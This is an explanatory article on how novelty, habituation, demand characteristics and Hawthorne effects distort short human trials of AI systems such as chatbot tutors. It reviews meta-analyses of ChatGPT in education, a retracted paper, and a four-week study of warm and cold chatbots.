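# Novelty effects and habituation as confounds in human trials of AI systems

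## What a short trial of an AI system can measure

A novelty effect is a temporary change in effort, ratings or results that occurs because a system is new to the user. Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that tiredness does not explain. Both matter in research on how AI systems affect people, because most of it relies on trials that last between an hour and a few weeks. New users behave differently than they will after a year, when some of their excitement and clumsiness will have worn off. Participants also know they are being studied, and they can often guess which result the researchers want.

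### A two-week trial of a chatbot tutor

Suppose a school wants to know whether a chatbot tutor helps pupils with algebra. It runs a randomised trial, in which a coin toss assigns each of 400 pupils to one of two groups. For two weeks, the treatment group does homework with the tutor, while the control group carries on with ordinary homework. Then everyone sits the same test. The treatment effect is the difference that the tutor makes to the average score, and the school estimates it by subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's. If the treatment group averages 68 and the control group 64, the estimate is 4 points.

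Four points on an unfamiliar test mean little to an outsider, so researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 16, the effect size is 4/16, or 0.25 standard deviations. With bell-shaped scores, a pupil in the middle of the tutor group would then beat about 60% of the control group. (The division has a trap of its own. A school with more uniform pupils has a smaller standard deviation, and the same 4 points would there count as a larger effect.)

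That calculation does not account for time. Suppose the school keeps both groups going and tests them again, and the gap is 4 points after two weeks, 2 points after two months, and 1 point from then on. The lasting effect, meaning the difference a system makes once its use has become routine, is 1 point. The two-week trial measured the early effect correctly, but a head teacher who bought the tutor expecting a gain of 4 points a year later would overestimate its effect by a factor of four. A short trial can also underestimate the lasting effect. If pupils spend the first two weeks learning to ask the tutor useful questions, the gap might be 1 point at two weeks and 5 by spring.

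Software companies meet this problem constantly because they run randomised trials (A/B tests) on their own users. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe one from the Microsoft News homepage. For the treatment group only, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button at the top of the page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the gap in clicks on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. According to the team, people who expected Outlook.com kept clicking, tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked, and stopped once they had learned what had changed. Microsoft ended the test midway to avoid annoying more users. The click counts were accurate, but the apparent success reflected temporary confusion. Companies still often use short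 tests to judge long-term effects when they decide what to ship, according to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023).

### Six distortions and their usual direction

An early effect can differ from a lasting one for several reasons. The right-hand column below shows whether each usually makes a short trial's estimate higher or lower than the lasting effect.

| Term | Meaning | Usual push |
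|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect | A temporary change in effort, ratings or results because a system is new to the user | Too high |
| Habituation | A decline in response to a stimulus as it repeats, which tiredness does not explain | Too high, because the trial ends before the response has weakened |
| Familiarisation | Learning to use a system well, which makes its measured benefit grow with time | Too low |
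| Demand characteristics | Cues in a study that tell participants what result the researchers hope for, and so change what they do or report | Towards the hoped-for result, so usually too high |
| AI placebo effect | A change in expectations, ratings or performance that comes from believing that an AI is helping | Usually too high |
| Hawthorne effect | A change in behaviour that comes from knowing that one is in a study | Moves both groups; the push on the gap between them is uncertain |

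Novelty concerns a person's interest in the system as a whole, while habituation concerns their response to one repeated stimulus, such as an AI tutor's praise or its reminder to check an answer. A pupil may stay fond of the tutor and still stop reading the reminder. These effects do not always favor the system, because a short trial that measures a harm that fades with use, such as distraction, will make the system look worse than it is.

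The word "usually" in the table matters most for novelty. Most participants in robot studies have never dealt with a robot, and their interactions are often more positive at first, according to *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*. The size of the boost varies with what each person has done, read or seen on film, and unreasonable early expectations can lead to disappointment. Novelty can also put people off from the start. *Novelty Knows No Boundaries* (Smedegaard, 2022) surveys how different sciences treat novelty and finds that it can produce anxiety and avoidance as well as interest and exploration. A trial among wary users could easily underrate a system that they would come to like.

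Different measures in the same trial can also change differently over time. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) reports a 28-day study in which 31 people used AI self-modelling, a technique that shows people a version of themselves succeeding, to help with fitness. The benefit accelerated early and then levelled off, but participants' comments showed habituation, so someone who read only the comments would have expected a decline.

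In most trials, several of these processes run at once. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list initial excitement, belief in a tool and learning how it behaves among the things that skew users' perceptions before they settle. Excitement and belief push an early estimate up, while inexperience pushes it down. A short trial may therefore find no effect because two large effects cancelled out, rather than because the tool does nothing.

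The Hawthorne effect is named after a Western Electric telephone factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where productivity rose between 1924 and 1933 among a selected group of workers whom managers supervised intensively as part of a research programme. A methodology textbook gave the effect its name in 1953, and people have argued about what the effect is ever since. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, by McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, covers 19 studies designed to test for it. Most gave some evidence that taking part in research changes behaviour, but the studies differed too much to support a confident estimate of the effect's size.

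Individual cases give some idea of the effect's size. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes an experiment in which Schwartz and colleagues sent a random sample of households five postcards saying that they were in a study of electricity use. The households received no other intervention, yet their monthly consumption fell by 2.7%. The article's main subject is a sleep trial in which participants' sleep and blood chemistry improved between screening and random assignment, before anyone had received the treatment.

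### Why randomisation leaves them in place

Random assignment spreads the traits that pupils bring to a trial, such as ability, parental help and a love of gadgets, across both groups, so that they balance on average whether or not anyone has measured them (Nossaman and Nossaman, 2022, *Hawthorne Effect*). But the tutor's novelty arises after assignment, when the treatment group first opens the tutor, and only in that group. Subtracting the control group's average removes only what the two groups share, so it doesn't remove the effect of novelty.

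The 4 points in the example might consist of 1 point of lasting benefit, plus 4 points from the extra effort pupils make because the system is new, minus 1 point they lose while learning to use it. The trial measures only the total. With 40,000 pupils, the school would know much more precisely that the early effect was 4 points, but it still could not tell that the lasting effect was 1. Deaton and Cartwright make the general point in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that randomisation does not equalise everything other than the treatment.

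Comparing two groups that are both being observed cancels out the Hawthorne effect only if being in a study adds the same amount to everyone's result, whatever else they receive. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, call this the additivity assumption and argue that it is untenable in trials that try to change behaviour. They describe two ways it can fail. First, people may be able to change only so much. If the study itself has already prompted pupils to work harder, an AI tutor has less room to improve their results, and the trial underestimates its effect. Second, the study may prepare people for the treatment. In one experiment that McCambridge and colleagues cite, a long questionnaire about sexual behaviour made adolescents more receptive to the programme that followed and affected their later use of condoms. The trial therefore measured the combined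 effect of the questionnaire and the programme, and the programme might well achieve less without the questionnaire.

Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms raised the uptake of flu vaccination (*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, 2022). Uptake rose in both groups, at a time when public health data showed it falling. They suspected that the trial itself had caused the rise. If so, any effect of the posters and pamphlets would have had to show up on top of an unrelated rise.

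Being assigned to the control group can also change how pupils behave. Pupils who wanted the tutor but got worksheets may stop trying, which widens the gap between the groups and makes the tutor look better. They may also find a chatbot of their own, which narrows the gap. McCambridge and colleagues give the older names for these reactions, "resentful demoralization" and "compensatory rivalry", and attribute both to pupils' disappointment with their random assignment. Compensatory rivalry is probably a particular problem in AI trials, because a pupil with a phone can get something close to the treatment in about a minute.

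Researchers can give both groups the same belief by using a sham AI, a control condition in which they tell participants that an AI is helping when none is, but the control group still gets no practice with the real system.

### Whether novelty is a confound

Strictly speaking, a confounder is an outside cause that differs between the groups and is mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Early excitement is not a confounder in this sense, because the tutor causes it. The 4 points are a real effect of the tutor, since the excitement leads to extra effort, which raises the score. This is one of the ways the tutor works, much as a painkiller may help people recover partly by letting them sleep.

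Some writers use "confounder" more loosely than this. Nossaman and Nossaman count the changed behaviour of patients who know they are in a study as an additional confounder of randomised trials. *Threats to External Validity*, a course page on research methods, instead classifies novelty and the Hawthorne effect as limits on how far a result generalises beyond the conditions of the study. The second classification suits novelty better, because the estimate is right for the people and weeks in the trial, and the mistake is applying it to other weeks.

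Smedegaard also objects to treating novelty as "noise" to be removed. Standard advice in robotics includes letting participants play with the robot for a while before data collection begins. Smedegaard replies that a social robot is deeply new to people because it seems both alive and not alive, and that how they make sense of it is a large part of what the field should study. Some first reactions will become permanent, and nobody yet knows which. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of isolated students living with a robot pet, similarly treats novelty as an informative feature of a person's encounter with a technology, rather than a property of the technology.

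This is a good argument for studying first encounters, but not for treating them as forecasts, and Smedegaard does not use it that way. Whether novelty distorts a trial's result depends on the claim being tested. A museum that wants a talking guide for one-time visitors should measure the first hour, including the excitement, because those visitors won't use the guide again. A school that wants a tutor for the year needs to know how well it works over that year, so the early excitement is a confound in the ordinary, loose sense of the word.

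Some of the other distortions behave differently from novelty here. Demand characteristics bias even a claim about the first day, because outside the study there is no researcher to please. Belief in AI is a mixed case. People hold beliefs about AI outside trials too, so some of the placebo effect will continue in ordinary use for as long as the product's reputation lasts. In the school's case, novelty itself may have a lasting benefit. Pupils who work unusually hard for two weeks because the tutor is new may learn some algebra that they still know in the spring, after the novelty has gone.

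### How long current studies last

The length of AI studies varies by field. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that research on AI emotional support has largely used single sessions. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), which concerns a guide robot for blind people, reports that most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours. Studies of tools that use language models to help people track and reflect on their moods have often run longer. Of 45 such studies in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), 28 lasted a week or more. But only seven of the 45 compared separate groups of people. Most compared the same people before and after using the tool, or with and without it, and a plain before-and-after comparison lacks even the protection of a control group.

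*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that novelty may inflate scores in short evaluations, but its example of a long evaluation lasts only one week. Randomised trials of chatbots usually last a few weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites trials of three, four and, at the longest, twelve weeks. Yet the worries that prompt such trials, such as emotional dependence and the loss of skills, concern use over months or years. Chatbots have been publicly available since 2022 and are now part of many people's daily lives, so for these users the effect that matters is the one that remains once use is routine.

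Daily use also changes who takes part in a trial. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports a two-week study of how people reflect on a language model's answers. Most participants were already frequent users, and the researchers caution that newcomers might have behaved differently. Chatbots are no longer new to frequent users, although a particular tutor or feature may be. Novelty effects are strong after a system changes as well as after it first appears, so they can return if developers update an AI product during a trial.

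## Novelty: how newness raises ratings, effort and test scores

A tool's newness can improve a trial's results because pupils expect the tool to be better or because they pay more attention to it. Pupils who believe that newer products are better may rate an AI tutor highly before it has taught them anything. Even without this belief, pupils may look more closely at an unfamiliar screen, try more of the tool's functions and spend longer on the exercises.

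Attention probably falls as the tool becomes familiar. The belief can last as long as people call the product new, and they have a reason to keep doing so if the developer releases a version every few months. Belief also tends to affect ratings and stated preferences, while attention affects effort and, if pupils use that effort well, test scores.

### What a "new" label changes

To measure the belief by itself, researchers need two tools that differ only in how new they seem. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people four such pairs: two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The tools in each pair worked identically but differed in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The team varied which colour carried which label, which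 tool came first and where each tool was placed, so that a preference for blue mice, for example, would not be mistaken for a preference for new ones. After each pair, participants said which tool they preferred.

In the pair where the label worked best, 37 of 48 participants (77%) preferred the "new" version. A majority that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments, even allowing for this being the best of four pairs. Participants also rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it was labelled "new".

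The label had less effect on what people did. They missed their targets 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors on the "new" keyboard, while their speed changed less. Perhaps believing that a device was better led them to pay slightly more attention. But the effects on performance varied across tasks and measures, and an experiment with many measures will show a few differences by chance, so the 9.7% deserves less confidence than the 77%.

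In the chatbot study, participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one, and this preference, rather than the label, drove the ratings. The 11.6% doesn't measure novelty, because preferring a chatbot and rating it higher express the same opinion. The label could still have affected ratings indirectly, by influencing which chatbot people preferred. One possible reason the chatbot result differs is that a chatbot gives people more to judge. Two conversations with the same chatbot seldom go the same way, and one unusually good answer may affect a rating more than a label does.

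Ma and colleagues measured each person's "technology readiness", meaning how inclined someone is to welcome and adopt new technology. People who scored high differed in their basic skill with the tools, but the label still swayed their judgments. A school therefore can't remove this bias by running its trial only with pupils who are keen on computers.

Ma and colleagues cite medical studies in which a treatment appeared to work better when it was presented as the novel, experimental option than when it served as the control. Other labels can also raise expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) found that calling a computer mouse AI-assisted raised the performance people expected but not the performance they achieved.

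In the label experiment, the "old" mouse was as unfamiliar to participants as the "new" one. Outside the laboratory, people usually already know the old version, and newness can then lower a product's ratings. HSE University's *Overcoming Baby Duck Syndrome* describes a common preference for older interfaces, which arises because people judge every update by the version they encountered first. In the university's study, showing people the updated interface again was enough to reduce the bias and improve their opinions of the update. A school that moves pupils from a chatbot they use daily to an unfamiliar AI tutor could therefore get poor ratings in the first week and better ones later. If its pupils have never used a chatbot, the early ratings are more likely to be too high.

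Ma and colleagues studied only first use, so they did not measure how long a preference for the "new" version lasts. Evidence on duration comes mainly from research on attention, much of it involving classroom computers that are now obsolete.

### Clark's argument from classroom computers

In 1983 the educational researcher Richard Clark argued in *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* that a teaching medium only delivers instruction and does not itself cause learning. Bernard and Naidu, in *Integrating Research into Instructional Practice*, recall that this stunned many people in the field and set off several years of dispute. Few objected to the claim about television, because experiments in the 1950s and 1960s had often found that televised lessons made no difference. The claim met more resistance when applied to computers, because dozens of studies had found that pupils learned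 more with them.

Clark needed another explanation for those studies' results, and he attributed them partly to novelty. He argued that pupils pay more attention to a medium that is new to them, and sometimes work harder and persist for longer. This raises their scores, but the advantage shrinks as the medium becomes familiar.

The evidence came from a meta-analysis by Kulik, Bangert and Williams, which pooled the results of many studies of computer teaching in secondary schools. Computers raised scores by 0.56 standard deviations in studies that lasted four weeks or less, 0.3 in studies of five to eight weeks, and 0.2 in longer ones. A pupil in the middle of the computer group would therefore beat about 71% of the control group in the shortest studies, but only 58% in the longest. If novelty caused the whole drop, it accounted for nearly two thirds of the benefit in the shortest studies.

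Clark's paper gives a reason for doubt, acknowledging that studies of college students showed no such pattern. The college figures come from *Effectiveness of Computer-Based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980), which gathered 59 evaluations. In some, students used the computer for a whole course, and in others for a single unit that usually took a week or two. On average, computers raised examination scores by 0.25 standard deviations. The correlation between a study's length and the size of its effect was close to zero, at −0.08, where −1 would mean a perfect decline. With 54 studies of examination results, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.19, so a mild decline remains possible.

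Only one feature of the college studies predicted their results, and that was who did the teaching. When different teachers took the computer class and the conventional class, the average effect was 0.51. When one teacher took both, it was 0.13. Clark ranked novelty below differences of this kind. A teacher who builds a computer course has to set out objectives, write exercises and prepare tests, and students might learn more from that preparation whether it reaches them on a screen or on paper. Kulik and colleagues thought that preparing the computer lessons might even have improved the same teacher's conventional classes, which would narrow the gap between them. (Novelty could be at work among the teachers as well. A lecturer who volunteers to try out a new machine may simply be more enthusiastic than the colleague teaching the control group.)

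The college review also casts doubt on the idea that novelty worked by making students put in more hours. In the eight studies that recorded teaching time, computer classes took about 2.25 hours a week, compared with 3.5 for conventional ones. Unless students also studied more on their own, which these figures don't cover, any benefit from novelty must have come from closer attention over a shorter time.

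Evaluators tested PLATO, a large educational computer network, at five community colleges in Illinois. Students and teachers reacted favourably, but PLATO had no significant effect on achievement. The label experiment had similarly changed opinions without changing performance.

Novelty cannot fully explain Clark's figures, because even the longest secondary-school studies showed a benefit of 0.2. Kulik and Kulik (1991) later extended the pool to 254 controlled studies in *Effectiveness of Computer-Based Instruction* and found that computer teaching usually had positive effects.

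### Why short and long studies are a poor comparison

Each figure in the drop from 0.56 to 0.2 comes from a different set of studies, with different pupils, teachers and software. Nobody assigned the studies' lengths at random, so the drop could be due to pupils losing interest or to anything else that tends to go with length.

Longer studies may find smaller effects because they use broader tests. Researchers who study the algebra tutor from the earlier example for four weeks can test exactly the kind of equation it drilled. After a year, pupils sit an examination on the whole syllabus, and the tutor may have covered only part of it. The year-long study would then find a smaller effect even if the tutor taught that part equally well throughout. A broad examination may also spread pupils' scores further apart, so the same gain in points is a smaller effect when measured relative to that spread.

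Selective publication can create the same illusion. Short studies are cheap and may have few pupils. With 20 pupils in each group, the gap between groups has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, meaning luck alone would rarely produce it, while with 200 in each group 0.2 is enough. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 at every length, short studies are small and long ones large, and journals mostly print significant results. The published short studies will then show larger effects than the long ones, even if novelty plays no part.

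The comparison can also hide a real novelty effect, because learning accumulates. Suppose the tutor adds 1 point a week to a pupil's score for the first four weeks, and half of this comes from the extra effort pupils make while the tutor is new. From the fifth week, the novelty has worn off and the tutor adds half a point a week. If pupils forget nothing, the tutor has raised scores by 4 points after four weeks and 8 points after twelve. A reviewer comparing a four-week study with a twelve-week study would see the effect double and might well conclude that novelty played no part, although the weekly benefit had halved.

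Clark thought that flaws in the pooled studies had led researchers to overestimate what computers could do. Bernard and Naidu also point out that such flaws could just as easily have produced an underestimate.

It is better to follow the same people and measure the gap between the groups repeatedly. Ma and colleagues list gamified learning, which adds game elements such as points to lessons, among the technologies where engagement often jumps at first and then declines. When Rodrigues and colleagues followed a gamified system over 14 weeks, its effect fell and then partly recovered. A trial that stopped near the low point would have suggested that the benefit was disappearing. The recovery is consistent with students still learning to use the system while its newness wore off. A comparison of separate short and long studies could easily miss both the fall and the recovery.

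### Do the gains from ChatGPT shrink in longer studies?

If Clark's pattern were general, studies of generative AI should find their largest effects in the first few weeks. Recent meta-analyses mostly find the reverse, though they disagree about when effects peak. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 133 studies of large language models, most of which tested ChatGPT. Its results for knowledge and skills, in standard deviations, were as follows.

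| Length of use | Comparisons | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 week | 21 | 0.62 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| 1–4 weeks | 27 | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| 4–8 weeks | 38 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.97 |
| Over 8 weeks | 37 | 1.02 | 0.83 to 1.22 |

Huang and colleagues describe this as a dose–response pattern, in which more use brings more benefit. That fits the last three rows but not the first. The table is weak evidence that excitement lifts results in the first week, interest then fades, and skill takes over after a month, because the intervals for the two shortest bands overlap so much that the dip between them could easily be chance. The rows also describe different students, as Clark's figures did. About 88% of the variation in results across the analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

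Liu, Zuo and Lu, in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement*, found that the effect peaked at five to ten weeks. The average effect across their 37 studies was 0.577. Samples of 21 to 40 participants produced larger effects than samples of any other size, which should make readers cautious about the whole set. Selective publication would produce larger effects in smaller studies, whereas there is no obvious reason why ChatGPT would teach better in them.

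*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, updated every two months as new studies appear. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives an average effect of 0.52. The team now measures length in hours of use rather than weeks, because a ten-week course might involve ten hours with the tool or fifty. The estimated effect is 0.39 after one hour and grows by 0.14 each time the hours double, so it would be about 0.81 after eight hours.

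On that curve the first hour adds 0.39 and the ninth only about 0.02. The team converted hours to a logarithmic scale before fitting the model, so any rising effect would have flattened like this. Learning also tends to bring diminishing returns however interested the learner is. The curve is therefore good evidence that longer interventions have had larger effects, but almost no evidence about novelty, including whether it wears off quickly.

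The extra hours may not have caused the larger effects. In the same analysis, AI had an effect of 0.68 when both groups had a teacher, 0.21 when neither did, and 0.09 when the AI replaced the teacher. If the studies with teachers were also the longer ones, as seems likely for tools built into ordinary lessons, the teaching explains some of the effect attributed to hours. Strohmaier and colleagues examined each feature separately and warn that their results don't isolate the effects of features that occur together.

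The most useful comparison would be between students who had never used AI and students who used it every day. If novelty drives the gains, the newcomers should gain more at first, and the difference should then disappear. The meta-analysis cannot include this comparison because none of its 37 studies assessed how much students already knew about AI.

A cruder check is whether effects shrank as chatbots became ordinary, and in these studies they do not appear to have. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.42 for technology from 2022 and 0.74 for technology from 2025, with only weak evidence that the year matters. But the models improved greatly over the same period, which could have hidden a loss of novelty.

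Researchers do not agree on the average effect either. Doo and Park pooled 22 publications in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* and found an effect of 0.573, very close to the figure from Liu and colleagues. For programming courses, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports only 0.14, based on ten studies, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is consistent with no effect or modest harm. One suggested reason for the wide spread among the programming studies is that some students could still use the AI during the final test. Such a test measures what a student and a chatbot can do together, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the student learned anything.

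### The retraction, and the critique of the field

The best-known meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education has been retracted. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published it in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Nature Portfolio journal. It combined 51 studies and reported substantial benefits for learning. Within a month, readers had opened it online almost 400,000 times, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). Many shared it on social media as firm evidence for AI in schools.

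The editor retracted the paper on 22 April 2026 because "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined confidence in its conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal about the retraction. The notice gave no further detail, but critics had raised specific problems long before. Strohmaier and colleagues recount that Bartoš, Martinková and others published a reanalysis of the same data six days after the paper appeared. The reanalysis found signs of substantial publication bias but received much less attention than the paper. In 2025, Ilkka Tuomi criticised the paper for including studies from low-quality and possibly predatory journals, which charge authors to publish without proper checks.

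Because Wang and Fan's paper was retracted, none of its estimates, including any for studies of different lengths, should count for or against a novelty effect. The paper still has some influence, because Huang and colleagues drew on it when choosing their duration bands and deciding how to count results from the same study. The retraction doesn't invalidate their figures, since they searched for and coded their own set of studies. But they were working from much the same early literature, and pooling studies soundly doesn't correct the weaknesses in them.

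Tuomi's comments to 404 Media also suggest why that literature may be weak. A decent study usually takes many months to set up, and publishing it often takes another year or more. Reviews that appeared soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 therefore had to rely on work done quickly. Doo and Park, for instance, searched for studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. Even a twelve-week course in such a review took place within about two years of the release, when chatbots were still new to many students and teachers, so even the longer studies may have ended before use became routine.

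The problem extends beyond one retracted paper. O'Neill (2026), cited by Strohmaier and colleagues, audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious quality problems in every one.

Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and Kirschner (2025) argue in *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause* that a study of ChatGPT can be interpreted only if it describes exactly what the treatment group did, describes what the control group did, and uses a test that validly measures learning. They checked a subset of the experiments in another widely read meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, and only a small minority met all three conditions.

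This is Clark's main argument again, four decades later. For example, one class might use ChatGPT with new worksheets, regular feedback and a clear goal for each lesson, while another carries on as usual. If the ChatGPT class does better, the cause could be the chatbot, the worksheets or the extra attention that pupils give to anything new. A longer trial would not settle which. If the advantage shrank after two months, pupils might have tired of the chatbot, or the teacher might have run out of new worksheets. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet confidently attribute the observed gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled figures could be too low as well as too high.

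### A short trial among students who already used AI

A short trial can avoid these difficulties if the participants already know the tool. If they benefit too, newness cannot be the main explanation. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran such a trial at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college where more than 80% of students already used AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

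Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, against a control average of 56.3%. That is a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, although the evidence for this smaller gap is weaker and luck could plausibly explain it. (The standard deviations of the two tests differed, which is why the gain in points fell by almost half and the standardised gain by only a quarter.)

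Novelty is unlikely to explain most of the first gain. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and frequent use of AI for academic work best predicted who would. The students who opened ChatGPT therefore tended to be those to whom it was least new. Both groups also spent the same time on the task on average, though students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching.

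They also reported enjoying the work 11% more. A more likely reason than novelty is that the AI made a demanding task easier, and that kind of enjoyment could last for as long as people have the tool. An enthusiastic response in a short trial is therefore not proof of a novelty effect.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often than the others did, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. No one broke the rules in the second session. The result also comes from a single 35-minute task, so it cannot show what a term of such assignments would do. Still, the estimates are close to the average effect of 0.19 that Contractor and Reyes found across 14 other studies. That average is about a third of those reported by Liu and colleagues and by Doo and Park.

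The AI group's lead over the control group fell from 7.2 points to 3.9 over the week, but nobody used AI in the second session, so the fall can't be a sign that students were growing tired of it. The control group's scores also fell, from about 57% to 50%, as people forgot what they had read. The change in the lead was also small enough to be chance. To find out whether the benefit of AI fades with use, the researchers would have had to give the same students a new topic every week and let them keep using the AI.

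## Habituation: how responses weaken with repeated exposure

People often respond less to an AI system in the fourth week of a trial than in the first. They may have satisfied their curiosity about it, the study's daily questionnaires may have tired them out, or they may have habituated. Psychologists have studied habituation in a wide range of species and identified signs that help distinguish it from the other two explanations.

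### How to recognise habituation

A cat turns towards the sound of a bell but stops turning if the ringing continues. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn towards the next ring, according to *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*. Psychologists call this return of the old response dishabituation. It rules out muscle fatigue as the reason the cat stopped turning. Recordings show the same electrical activity as before in the early parts of the auditory system, so the cat had not stopped hearing the bell either.

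In 1966 Richard Thompson and William Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises. The response usually falls along a negative exponential curve, steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an AI tutor reminds a pupil to check each answer. The pupil spends 10 seconds on the first reminder and eventually settles at 2 seconds, with each repetition cutting the remaining difference by a fifth. The pupil spends 8.4 seconds on the second reminder, 3.1 on the tenth and 2.1 on the twentieth. Researchers who stopped after five reminders would report an average of 7.4 seconds, more than three times the eventual 2 seconds.

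If the stimulus stops for a while, the response tends to recover. Over several rounds of repetition and rest, it declines faster each time. Frequent stimuli and weak stimuli also speed up the decline. Researchers met in 2007 to revise the list of these characteristics, and *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) made substantial changes to only a few. It added long-term habituation, in which some of the decline persists for "hours, days or weeks" (quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*). After a school holiday, the pupil might read the tutor's reminder again but stop sooner than before.

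Rewards can become less effective in the same way. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the list to animals working for a reward. It predicts that they will slow down within a session, start faster again after a long break, and slow down more quickly by the fifth daily session than on the first day. If an AI tutor's praise works as a reward, pupils should respond to it most at the start of each session, and their response should fade faster within sessions as the days pass.

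To help work out why a response has weakened, researchers can pause the stimulus for a while or change it.

| Why the response weakened | After a break | After the stimulus changes |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Recovers at least partly | Recovers, unless the new stimulus closely resembles the old one |
| Fatigue | Recovers | Stays weak |
| Satisfied curiosity | Stays weak | Recovers if there is something new to find out |

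Researchers need both tests because they can't tell habituation from fatigue after a break, or from curiosity after a change. In the tutor trial, the school could pause the reminder for a week for some randomly chosen pupils and reword it for others, but it would have to keep the setting the same. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it develops, so pupils who ignore the reminder in the classroom might still read it at home.

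### Warm and cold chatbots over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people's reactions to a chatbot over 20 conversations. They studied the effects of a chatbot behaving as though it wants a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had its own experiences.

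The team built five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that is associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it while the model wrote its replies.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can undo them by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations where the user did this, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. If participants had gradually persuaded the cold chatbots to be friendly, ratings of warm and cold chatbots would have converged even if nobody's tastes had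 changed, which would have confounded the measurement of habituation.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The team randomly assigned each person one of the five versions of the chatbot, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a type of topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy). Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was from 0 to 100. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, so bored participants dropping out is unlikely to explain much of the trend.

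In the first conversation, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People tired of the warm chatbots, and their ratings of them fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points in total. But ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points in total, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Anyone who looked only at the gap would therefore think habituation was about twice as strong as it was.

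The rise also makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. Everyone had the same schedule of conversations and questionnaires, and if it had worn people out, ratings of the cold chatbots should have fallen too. Satisfied curiosity is harder to exclude, because each person kept the same version throughout and had no break longer than a weekend. (The weekends do offer a rough test. If people had habituated, their ratings should have recovered slightly on Mondays.)

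Participants rated warm and cold chatbots as about equally helpful, with an average difference of 0.2 points that stayed stable over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people habituated to the pleasure of talking to a warm chatbot while their view of its usefulness held steady. That conclusion fits the comparison between warm and cold chatbots, but the results by topic complicate it. Relative to conversations about policy, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session, faster than their engagingness ratings. Perhaps a chatbot's advice on personal worries becomes repetitive after a while.

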